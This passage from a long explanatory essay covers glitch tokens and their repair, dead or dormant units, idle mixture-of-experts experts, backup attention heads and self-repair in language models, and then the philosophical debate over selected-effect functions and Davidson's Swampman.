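One glitch token that Tang and colleagues repaired by substitution is "fortawesome", the name of a maker of website icons. When the model receives this name as a single token, it describes a game about building forts. Adding a space in the middle splits the name into familiar tokens, and the model then correctly describes an icon library. GlitchPatch gets the benefit of the split without adding the space.

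The preparation happens once for each model:

1. The program takes a glitch token's bytes and lists ways to cover them, in order and without gaps, using only tokens that passed all three tasks. Every such sequence decodes to exactly the same text.
2. A quick score, based on how often the pieces and neighbouring pairs of pieces fail, ranks the sequences. The best eight go forward.
3. Each of these has to pass three fresh tests, one for repeating, one for spelling and one for counting.
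4. Twelve more tests compare the surviving sequences with the original token, and the program picks the best.
5. The winner has to pass four final tests. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token.

The comparison in step 4 uses the score

U = N_fix / m − κ · N_reg / m₊ − λ · Δ / B

Here m is the number of tests (12), N_fix is how many the original token failed but the replacement passes, m₊ is how many the original passed, and N_reg is how many of those the replacement fails. Δ is the number of extra tokens, and B is the maximum the program allows (8). The constants κ and λ are 2 and 0.02, and a replacement needs a score above 0.05.

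The rule heavily penalizes a replacement that breaks tests the original token passed. If a token passes 3 of the 12 tests, a replacement that fixes 8 of the 9 failures with two extra tokens and breaks nothing scores 8/12 − 0.005, or about 0.66. If the replacement also breaks one of the three tests that the original passed, a penalty of 2 · 1/3 lowers the score to −0.005, and the program rejects it.

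When a user later types the string, the system looks up the glitch token and passes the replacement sequence to the unchanged model. The success rate averaged 85.10%, ranging from 80.50% in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% in Llama-3.1-70B. The share of the vocabulary that failed at least one task fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token got worse, but this is a consequence of the design rather than an experimental finding about the model, because the system never replaces normal tokens.

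### Where the fault lies

The successful swaps are the best evidence that many of these failures start at the embedding row. They are also consistent with later layers that work properly but receive a kind of row they were not trained to handle.

Repetition doesn't cleanly test whether a glitch token's untrained embedding row causes the failure, because the task usually depends on two rows. The model has to read the token's embedding row and then produce the token through its output row, which training has pushed down. If the token is swapped for smaller pieces that spell the same text, the model can copy them one by one without using either row, so a success doesn't show which row caused the original failure. Spelling and counting are more informative because their correct answers don't usually contain the glitch token.

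The swap is also weak evidence about whether the original row lacked training, because breaking a word into pieces can help with any token whose spelling the model never learned well, including common words. Splitting a word can also cause failures. Before designing GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues tried deleting the tokenizer's merge rules for all glitch tokens at once. Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer could then no longer form "rastructure", or the normal token "Infrastructure", which depends on it. It split that word into three pieces, and the model failed on it. Across the vocabulary, 6.48% of Qwen's normal tokens and 9.73% of Llama's began to fail. These failures don't show that the pieces were untrained, since a model can also fail on an unfamiliar combination of familiar pieces.

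If a bad row were the only problem, almost any sequence of well-trained pieces should work. But when Tang and colleagues replaced only the glitch token with the two pieces that the tokenizer had merged to make it, they fixed just 38% to 44% of cases in the three models they tried, though some of those pieces were glitch tokens themselves. Splitting the token into characters or bytes fixed about half. For Qwen3.8-27B, trying only the top-ranked sequence fixed 71.83%, and trying eight fixed 87.50%. The headline rate therefore depends partly on how well the program searches. It shows that the model can usually handle at least one spelling of the string, but not that the bad row is the only problem.

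In everyday use, many of these tokens seem to do no harm. Tang and colleagues ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, in which 489 questions contained a token that GlitchPatch replaces. The replacement changed whether the answer was right in only 7 of them, correcting five and making two wrong. On tasks where the answer depended directly on the string, such as copying a sentence or completing code with an unusual function name, the replacement raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The rows for most of the tokens in those 489 questions probably carry enough meaning for reading but too little detail about spelling.

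A further test suggests that some rows lack more than spelling information. Tang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token, using the same text with and without the repair. The repair lowered the loss on those tokens by 3.8% on average. The original row had therefore made the following text slightly harder to predict, even though the model wasn't asked to spell or repeat anything.

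About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no alternative sequence, mostly because they are single bytes or other short units. The program also skips control tokens. So the repair can't fix the impossible bytes and reserved tokens, which are the most likely to have no history of use.

### Repairs inside the model

Other methods change the model itself, and Tang and colleagues tested three of them on the same tokens. GlitchEdit, which blends a token's embedding row with the rows of one to ten normal neighbours, fixed 58.39% of the tokens. In a model with separate input and output tables, GlitchEdit changes nothing else, so its success locates the fault more directly than the swap does. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small set of trained weights that switch on for the glitch tokens, fixed 70.73%. Its success is harder to interpret because the added weights might correct the row's effects or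 work around a weakness elsewhere in the model.

GlitchProber leaves the row in place and intervenes later in the network. Tang and colleagues' version records how units respond to 2,000 reference tokens, then corrects units that respond abnormally to a glitch token, mostly between 60% and 90% of the way through the network. An untreated row can therefore cause a measurable disturbance deep in the model, but correcting the disturbance there fixed only 24.63% of the tokens. The useful information may already have been lost at the input, or the correction may have been too crude. All of these figures come from the team behind the competing method, who had to adapt the older methods to newer models.

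### A glitch without a glitch token

For Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues rely on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026). Hruss found that Opus 5 responded to the words "see the below" followed by a dash on a separate line with what looked like messages from other people, and at first suspected a leak of other users' prompts. When Hruss asked about the replies, the model consistently attributed the text to the user.

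Hruss came to think that Opus 5 was treating the prompt as unfinished and filling in the rest, as a language model does by default before its developers train it to act as an assistant. "See the math proof below" produced a proof and "see the story below" produced a story, which fits this explanation. These replies also show that the model understood the words, whereas replies to " SolidGoldMagikarp" were unrelated to the string.

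The effect was also inconsistent. One commenter got it about 70% of the time after changing the type of dash, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through its API. Changing the dash changes a token, so a token could play some part. But dashes are common in training text, and they often mark a break between one piece of text and the next. Outsiders can't inspect Opus 5's weights to rule out an unusual row, but the strange replies depended on the form of the whole prompt, and nothing in the reports points to an untrained token.

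## Units that never activate and pathways that rarely run

A neglected token is easy to locate because it is listed in the vocabulary and has a fixed row in the embedding table. No such list exists for neglected parts deeper in the network. Researchers find them by running text through the model and recording which units and heads respond, so their results depend on the text they use.

### How a unit goes silent

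Write a unit's weighted sum as

a = w · x + b

where x holds the numbers from the previous layer, w holds the unit's weights, and b is one more adjustable number, the bias. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs y = max(0, a). Write g for ∂L/∂y, the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = g · x  and  ∂L/∂b = g,  if a > 0

∂L/∂w = 0  and  ∂L/∂b = 0,  if a < 0

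When the sum is negative, a small change in w or b leaves the output at zero, so the loss doesn't change and the gradients for w and b are zero. The weights that carry the unit's output to later layers also have zero gradients, because those gradients are proportional to y. If the sum is negative for every training input, the unit is dead on that data, and plain gradient descent doesn't change w or b.

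A single bad step can do this. Suppose a unit has w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and the training set has two inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 1). The output for the first input is too high, with g = 2, and the learning rate is 0.5, far larger than in real training. The step subtracts 0.5 · 2 · (1, 1) from w and 0.5 · 2 from b.

| Stage | w | b | Sum for first input | Sum for second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
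| After the step | (1, −2) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Later, when the second input reaches the unit as (4, 1) | (1, −2) | −1 | −2 | 1 |

After the step, the unit outputs zero for both inputs, although only the first needed correcting. The last row shows how the unit can recover. Its own weights haven't changed, but training has changed an earlier layer, which now turns the second input into (4, 1). The sum is positive again, so the unit receives gradients again. Because a dead unit passes no gradient back to earlier layers, this change has to come through other units. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a similar toy model and concludes that units often become inactive during training but rarely stay inactive for all of it.

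Weight decay can also revive a unit if developers apply it to the weights but not the biases, as many do. With weights w = (−1, −1), bias b = 0.5 and input (1, 1), the sum is −1.5. Once decay has shrunk the weights to a fifth of their size, the sum is 0.1 and the unit activates.

If an unusual input activates a dead unit, the unit adds its output times its outgoing weights to what later layers receive. Those weights may be random starting values or leftovers from early training that no longer suit the later layers. Either way, the contribution starts small, because the unit's output is close to zero when its summed input has only just become positive. An untrained embedding row has no such threshold, so the first layer receives all of it as soon as the token occurs.

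### Silent from the start, or silenced by training

Some units are dead before training begins. *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (Lu et al., 2019) examines the extreme case, in which a whole network is "born dead" (quoted in *Farkas layers*, 2019). According to *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020), Lu and colleagues showed that networks with symmetric random starting weights all end up dead as their depth approaches infinity, and that asymmetric starting weights can prevent this.

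The reason is easy to see for a single input. If the weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are zero, each unit has an even chance of a negative sum. All n units in a layer are silent together with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and then every later layer receives only zeros. Over k layers, the probability that this happens somewhere is

1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ

At a depth of 100, that is 99.8% for layers of four units and about 9% for layers of ten. Language models have thousands of units per layer and also carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, so the whole network doesn't die this way. A single unit still can, if its sum is negative for all the data. If it stays inactive throughout training, data never updates it, just as data never updates the embedding row of an absent token.

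More often, training silences a unit that used to respond. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) trained two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. After training, units in layers without skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, were generally active on fewer than half of the inputs, and this share tended to fall from the first layer to the last. Their analysis of a single unit shows that it can die whatever its starting weights.

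The problem is worse when the data keep changing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows agents that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. It compares each unit's average activity with the average for its layer. For unit i in a layer of H units, the score is

s_i = E|h_i| / ((1/H) · Σ_k E|h_k|)

where h_i is the unit's output and E is the average over a stated set of inputs. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. With τ = 0 this means exactly silent, and a higher τ also catches units that barely respond. The dormant share rose steadily as the agents trained.

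*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found the same trend in a network that repeatedly learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently each time. The network learned more slowly as the share of units with a constant output grew. Methods that stopped units from dying reduced this slowdown considerably, which suggests that the dead units were part of the cause. Units like these were useful on earlier tasks and became inactive later.

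The number of units that count as dead also depends on the inputs. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the number of dead units fell during training. The test grew from 5 classes of image to 100, and with more images, at least one was more likely to activate any given unit.

### Counting silent units in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted the units that never activated in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT's ReLU units output either zero or a positive number, so it is clear whether a unit is active. The researchers ran more than 20 million tokens through each model, including encyclopedia articles, mathematics exercises, Reddit posts, code, court documents and medical abstracts, and recorded which units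 ever gave a positive output.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units never activated. These dead units were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead units, and their other units activated less often. The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no dead units. Voita and colleagues think this is because it rescales its numbers after each block of units, whereas the other models do so before.

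Voita and colleagues also found that many of the active units in the early layers respond to a single word and its variants, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model has 5,351 such units. They suggest that a large model has enough units to reserve some for individual words and phrases, because the number of such simple patterns is limited. Some of the silent units could therefore detect phrases too rare to occur in the test text. OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, so a unit that responds once in 10 million tokens would have been active about 18,000 times in training. It could still stay silent through a test of 20 million tokens.

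The count therefore mixes units that may never have worked, units that may have stopped working early on, and units that may be well trained for rare phrases. When a unit of the last kind responds to its phrase, it is doing what training shaped it to do, so it is not malfunctioning. Voita and colleagues also found units that are active only at the first few positions of a text. These units look almost dead in a count over all tokens, even though every training document begins with those positions.

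### Activation functions that rarely output zero

OPT dates from 2022, and most newer language models use smoother functions than ReLU. Two common ones are GELU, which multiplies the sum by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, and SiLU, which multiplies the sum by 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). Neither has a flat region where the derivative is exactly zero:

| Function | Output at a = −3 | Derivative at a = −3 | Output at a = −6 | Derivative at a = −6 |
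|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.000000006 | −0.00000004 |
| SiLU | −0.142 | −0.088 | −0.015 | −0.012 |

At a sum of −6, a SiLU unit still receives a usable gradient, while a GELU unit receives almost none. Adam's rescaling can turn a tiny gradient into a step of ordinary size if the gradient keeps pointing the same way and isn't far smaller than the constant Adam adds to the divisor, but it can't produce a step from a gradient of zero.

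So the strict definition of a dead unit hardly applies to current language models, and the OPT figures don't carry over to them. Researchers have to use a threshold such as τ instead, and the number of dormant units depends on where they set it. Some recent work also looks at whether a unit still learns. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) counts a unit as frozen when its weights and bias stop learning, which can also happen to a unit stuck at a high output. It tracked dead and duplicate units in several kinds of network, including a vision transformer, which has a design close to that of language models. The share of dead and duplicate units rose during training on changing tasks, while accuracy on the training data fell. These were continual-learning experiments, so they don't measure how many units a large language model leaves unused after one long training run.

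### Experts that the router passes over

A mixture-of-experts model can leave a whole block of units, called an expert, idle. In each layer, a small part called the router scores the experts for the current token, and only the few with the highest scores run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 128 experts per layer and runs four of them for each token, so each expert would process only about 3% of the tokens even if the router used them all equally.

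In one common design, the router has a row r_i for each expert and computes

p_i = exp(r_i · x) / Σ_j exp(r_j · x)

The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its p_i. Only the chosen experts receive gradients from the loss, which makes routing unstable. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it even more tokens, while neglected experts do not improve. Without a correction, the router can collapse onto a few experts and leave the others almost untrained.

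Developers usually add a correction. A widely used version, from Google's Switch Transformer (2021), is an extra loss

L_balance = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives, P_i is its average routing probability, and α sets the strength. With four experts and perfectly even routing, the part after α is 4 · (4 · 0.25 · 0.25) = 1. If the first expert receives every token and has an average probability of 0.7, it is 4 · 1 · 0.7 = 2.8. The shares f_i are counts and carry no gradient, so training can lower this loss only by reducing the router's probabilities for overloaded experts. That raises the probabilities of the others until some tokens reach them.

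Data never updates the weights of an expert that receives no tokens. Its row in the router does change, because p_i for a chosen expert depends on the scores of all the others. Whenever a higher p_i for the chosen expert would lower the loss, the training step pushes the idle expert's score down. The idle expert resembles the embedding row of an absent token in an untied model, and its router row resembles that token's output row. An expert that received tokens early in training and then lost them to another expert belongs with the units that were active early and then stopped activating.

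The balancing loss makes both outcomes less likely, but it only evens out the experts' average share of tokens over training batches. An expert can receive a full share overall but almost no tokens from a particular language or subject. If an unusual prompt of that kind then reaches it, the expert has a long history of use, but almost none with similar text.

### Distances that training text rarely contains

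Attention heads get most of their training on short distances between positions. A text of n tokens contains n − d pairs of tokens that are d positions apart. In a text that fills the context window, the longer half of the possible distances therefore accounts for a quarter of the pairs, and the longest tenth for 1%. Most documents are much shorter than the window and contain no long-distance pairs.

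In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute to this imbalance the fact that open models could typically use no more than half of the context length they had trained on. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which effectively used about 64,000 of 128,000 tokens.

An and colleagues propose a remedy called STRING, which doesn't change the model's weights. When the model runs, STRING replaces the position values for long distances, which training covered poorly, with values for shorter distances that it covered well. This raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on two tests of long-context ability. GlitchPatch similarly replaces a glitch token with familiar tokens. In both cases, the later computation works much better when its input is of a familiar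 kind.

A glitch token has its own embedding row that can be undertrained, but a particular distance between tokens has no weights of its own in Llama and Qwen. These models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate a head's internal vectors by an angle that depends on position. The same well-trained head handles distances of 10 and 100,000, but training used it at the longer distance only a few times. Of the five histories, the closest match is a few updates from data, though it describes the whole pathway rather than any one part of it.

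### Heads that contribute more when others are removed

Backup heads are harder to classify. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them in GPT-2 small while tracing how the model completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over a drink, for example, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The researchers measured success by subtracting the other name's score from the correct name's score. The difference averaged 3.56, which means the model assigned the correct name about 35 times the probability of the other.

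Three of the model's 144 heads did most of the copying of the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads. To test their importance, they replaced the output of all three with its average over similar sentences about unrelated people. The difference in scores fell by only 5%, as other heads contributed more. The researchers called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads.

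These heads are hard to spot in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three Name Movers in two ways, and tested how well each ranking separated the eight documented backups from the rest. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the Name Movers were removed scored 0.94. Someone who tests components one at a time could easily conclude that the backups do very little.

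McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Later layers compensated most when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, making up for about 70% of the lost score. Later attention layers contributed more, and later blocks of units that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. The second effect was larger when the replaced layer was deeper.

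Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from special prompts to ordinary training text. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score after the removal of a head and ΔDE is the change in what that head itself adds to the score. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average. But the amount varied enormously from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

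### Why a model would have backups

The ability to compensate for removed heads is puzzling because nobody removes heads during normal use or deliberately removes them during training. McGrath and colleagues remark that the ability looks like a waste of parameters.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup came from dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. In one common form, dropout deletes individual links between positions. At a rate of 10%, a head that relies on one link to "Mary" would lose it in a tenth of the training steps, and three such heads would all lose theirs in about one step in a thousand. Over a long training run, that would be often enough to train the network to compensate. If dropout were the explanation, backup would have an ordinary training history and wouldn't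 be puzzling.

But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still compensated. They take this to disprove the hypothesis. It shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2, which was trained with it. They conjecture that a kind of "natural dropout" is responsible instead, in which gradient descent sometimes damages a component by accident, and a network that can cope does better during training. This conjecture would need evidence that such damage happens often enough to matter.

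Rushing and Nanda offer a simpler explanation, that the backup heads have a regular function. In more general text, they saw these heads move names even with nothing removed. When they fed the backups the internal state that the Name Movers normally receive, the backups also began to move names. Perhaps several heads respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, and the first one to act cancels the signal for those after it. If so, removing the first head leaves the signal in place for a later head to act on. This can't explain everything, since heads that do more basic work, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

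Wang and colleagues' description of the eight heads supports this view, since none of them was idle before the removal. Four already behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the wrong person's name.

Some of the apparent repair happens without a backup. Suppose one part adds x to a token's score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, as if something had replaced the other 0.7x. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a head in GPT-2 small that works like this. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's score. They attribute 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

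Simple arithmetic accounts for another part. Before the model computes its scores, it divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agreed with the others shortens the vector, and dividing by a smaller number raises what remains. Rushing and Nanda write S for the divisor before the removal and S′ for the one after it:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

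If the correct token's score is 10, the head added 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The division makes up the other 0.19 without any change in the other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two units in each that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these units, they turned their signal down gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

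E(λ) = own + γ · λ

A part with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.2 in normal operation, 0.3 when the signal is gone and 0.8 when the signal is reversed. According to the formula, the part follows one fixed rule throughout, although its contribution seems to change direction when the signal is gone if a researcher compares only the first two values. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, on the naming task that Wang and colleagues used, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

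A straight line is good evidence against a switch that flips only when a component fails. It is weaker evidence against backup more broadly, because a head that gradually does more as another does less would also produce a line with a negative slope. This distinction matters little for whether the response has a history of use, because ordinary text constantly moves the signal between the same two extremes, giving training many chances to shape the response.

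Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, add that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, on almost every token. The pattern was absent early in training. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often added to that contribution instead of opposing it. They warn that the pattern may be unrelated to self-repair. The pattern also can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, one of the two families without it.

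Counterweights and arithmetic may not explain all of the repair either. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and measured a total repair of 0.97. Weaker copy suppression explained some of it, but 0.51 came from changes in all the other heads and blocks of units. That remainder could include true backups and other kinds of counterweights. The paper also found compensation in a small model after a deliberately crude rounding of its retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. Developers often round weights to make a model cheaper to run, so backups may be used outside the laboratory, though only after training has ended.

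On this evidence, the backup heads are "trained but seldom used" only within a narrow task. They rarely determine the answer in sentences like the one about Mary and John, but they copy names in other text, which is enough to explain why they learned to do so. Only dropout or accidental damage during training would have trained them specifically to replace other heads, and there is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

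## Swampman, novel traits and the argument that nothing malfunctions

The embedding row of a token that never occurred in the training text is the clearest case of a component without a history of use, at least in a model with separate input and output tables. There is a short argument that such a row can't malfunction, however odd the model's reply when a user types the token:

1. A part malfunctions only if it has a function and fails to perform it.
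2. A part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind were selected for.
3. Nothing ever selected this row, or earlier versions of it, for anything.
4. So the row has no function and cannot malfunction.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

### Who accepts the premises

Both sides of the debate about the nature of functions accept the first premise, that a malfunction requires a function. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi defend the selected-effect account in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)* and define dysfunction as a trait's inability to perform the activity it was selected for. Their opponents, Dong and Piccinini, define malfunction in *Rethinking Biological Functions* as a failure to perform a function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation.

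The second premise comes from Millikan's 1984 book and Neander's 1991 papers. *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, by Christie, Brusse and colleagues, compares the main definitions. In Millikan's 1989 version, an item has a function only if it is a copy of earlier items that did the same thing, and exists partly because they did it. Neander defines an item's function as what items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genotype. Millikan makes an exception to the premise for some new items, which can derive a function from whatever produced them.

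Neander's definition, read literally, applies only to organisms. A language model has no ancestors or genotype in her sense, so none of its parts could malfunction, trained or not. Garson widens the account to cover things that persist without reproducing. He thinks a group of neurons gains a function if it outlasts another group because of what it does, and that a baby's piercing cry gains one if the baby keeps using it because it brings the father. I will assume for now that training a network is such a process.

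The third premise is about a particular component, and it is false of many neglected components. For instance, training shaped the output row of an absent token to keep that token out of the output. The embedding row of the Abkhaz word that GPT-5 couldn't repeat is a harder case, because training probably updated it a few times. Christie and colleagues complain that selected-effect theorists rarely specify how much influence selection must have had. Under Griffiths's definition, which they consider the weakest, any positive effect on fitness counts if ignoring it would make predictions of the trait's evolution less accurate. A few useful updates might then be enough to give the row a function. Millikan and Neander seem to require more, but Christie and colleagues can't tell how much more.

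Even if the Abkhaz row has a function, it may not be the one the user cares about. Its few updates would have selected for values that helped the model predict nearby words, which depends more on meaning than on spelling. GPT-5 returned a word with a similar meaning, so the row may have performed its function and failed only at a task outside it.

### Swampman

The second premise has a notorious consequence. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he called Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. But Davidson thought Swampman can't recognize his friends, because he has never met them, and didn't see how the sounds Swampman makes could mean anything.

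Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman lacks two histories. Davidson was concerned with the missing personal history of learning, while Millikan, who had described a similar double in 1984, was more concerned with the missing evolutionary history, which is the one that affects Swampman's organs. His heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did, but it isn't there because earlier hearts pumped. On the selected-effect account it therefore has no function, and if it stopped, Swampman would die without any organ having malfunctioned.

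Many critics think this consequence refutes historical theories, but Millikan accepts it. She writes that Swampman's organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests, and that if his brain makes good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

Millikan's defence rests on what she calls real kinds, which are groups whose members resemble each other for a good reason, so that studying a few teaches us about the rest. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of genes from a common stock and selection removes most of the harmful variants. Davidson and Swampman belong to a real kind because they have the same inner structure, but that doesn't put Swampman in the same kind as other people. We can infer that Swampman has a salivation reflex only because Davidson had one, and we can infer that Davidson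 had one because humans generally do. Nothing about humans in general makes it likely that a thing assembled by chance will salivate, since such things could vary molecule by molecule all the way to starfish and the Eiffel Tower. On her view, Swampman is neither tall nor short, because those words compare a creature with its biological group and he has none.

Millikan also considers whether the dispute is only about words. William James described such a dispute, in which campers argued over whether a man who circles a tree goes "around" a squirrel on its trunk that keeps its belly towards him. The two senses of "around" usually both apply, and when only one does, ordinary usage doesn't settle which is right. Millikan thinks "function" is different because real kinds determine what we can reliably infer.

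By that standard, untrained tokens are a good kind. Their rows resemble each other because the same training run had no examples of them, so Land and Bartolo could use a few known cases to find others. Glitch tokens are a much looser kind, since a model can fail on them for several unrelated reasons. Calling them all broken would hide a distinction that helps researchers predict what they will find in the weights.

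### Is an imaginary case a fair test?

In "Swampman Meets Swampcow" (1996), Neander replies to Davidson's example. According to Millikan, Neander argues that biologists define a species by descent, so Swampman is not a member of *Homo sapiens*, and that philosophers have no business changing that definition. Millikan agrees about the biology but asks why anything should depend on biologists' usage.

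Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, gives a fuller answer. He defends a theory of mental representation that rests on the same historical account of function. In an earlier paper, he had called Swampman "not even the start of an objection". In the 2022 paper, he grants that it would seem odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in. Still, he compares the case to Hilary Putnam's famous example of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but consists of another substance, XYZ. Chemists have discovered that water is H₂O, so XYZ would be fake water, and its mere possibility doesn't refute chemistry. If scientists have likewise discovered that everything that represents has a history of selection, Swampman would be a fake representer.

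The philosopher Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison fails. He argued that being H₂O explains how water behaves, but a history of selection doesn't explain what a brain state does now, because Swampman's brain states do the same things without the history. Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why its typical properties occur together in case after case. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop. Selection favoured this combination in each group separately, as a way of catching flying insects, rather than in a common ancestor. Papineau thinks representation is also a kind whose typical properties occur together because of selection.

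This is a reasonable answer to Schulte, but Papineau concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation operates today. The same is true of a network. To predict what a model will do with a row, we need the row's current values and the later layers, and two rows with the same values will have the same effect whatever their histories.

Papineau's reply also depends on Swampman being imaginary. If the world contained many swamp creatures, he says, scientists couldn't have concluded that selection is part of what representation is. Some critics therefore look for more realistic cases. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, restates the objection using only actual organisms. *Functions and mental representation* describes how genetic engineers could in principle produce human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection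 in the required sense, and concludes that representation should not depend on a history of selection.

Untrained rows are common, but they don't give critics of the historical account a counterexample. A counterexample would have to do a trained row's job without the training history, and untrained rows don't do that job.

### New traits that help at once

A new mutation is a more realistic example of a part that works without a history. Dong and Piccinini imagine a bacterium with a mutation that lets it digest a new type of sugar. The trait hasn't been selected for yet, but it already helps the bacterium survive, and they call it "clearly functional". They define functions by regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, so a trait can have a function before it has been selected for.

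Hundertmark and colleagues reply that most mutations alter an existing trait, and that the altered trait keeps its predecessor's function. Early eyes were patches of cells that detected light. Later, a fold in the patch made it sensitive to the light's direction. In the first animals with the fold, the patch's function was still to detect light, and sensing direction was a useful side effect. Sensing direction became a function once selection had favoured folded patches because of it. An ability that appeared from nowhere, as in the *X-Men* comics, would have no function, only accidentally beneficial effects.

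*Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini's reply, gives a new example, a bacterium that receives an antibiotic resistance gene from another bacterium and benefits immediately, without any selection in its own lineage. Hundertmark commented that the gene may well have been selected for elsewhere. If so, the example doesn't separate function from selection as cleanly as the new sugar does.

Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, also question whether their opponents can account for the first case of a new trait. If a function is a regular contribution, a trait that has contributed only once doesn't seem to have one. Dong and Piccinini suggest that a contribution could count as regular enough if natural selection could act on it. By this criterion, the new sugar trait would have a function from the start. The criterion still mentions selection, but as something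 that may happen later because the trait is useful.

A glitch token's row, after GlitchEdit has blended it with its neighbours, may be the closest thing in a language model to a helpful mutation. No gradient step produced the blend, yet it often works. Dong and Piccinini could say the blended row has a function from its first use, if a model's users can supply the goals. Hundertmark and colleagues would probably look for an older function that it has taken over from the neighbouring rows.

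The bacterium may show that a part can have a function before anything selects it, but only because the part already does something useful. An untouched embedding row has neither a history of selection nor a benefit, so neither side has a reason to give that particular row a function. It could only get a function from the kind of part it is, on the ground that embedding rows in general are useful. So someone can reject the second premise because of the bacterium and still reach the same conclusion about the row.

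### Working without a function, failing without a malfunction

Two facts about a part decide the verdict on the selected-effect account, namely whether it has the right history and whether it does something useful:

| Part | History of selection | Useful now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy heart | yes | yes | functions properly |
| A heart in cardiac arrest | yes | no | malfunctions |
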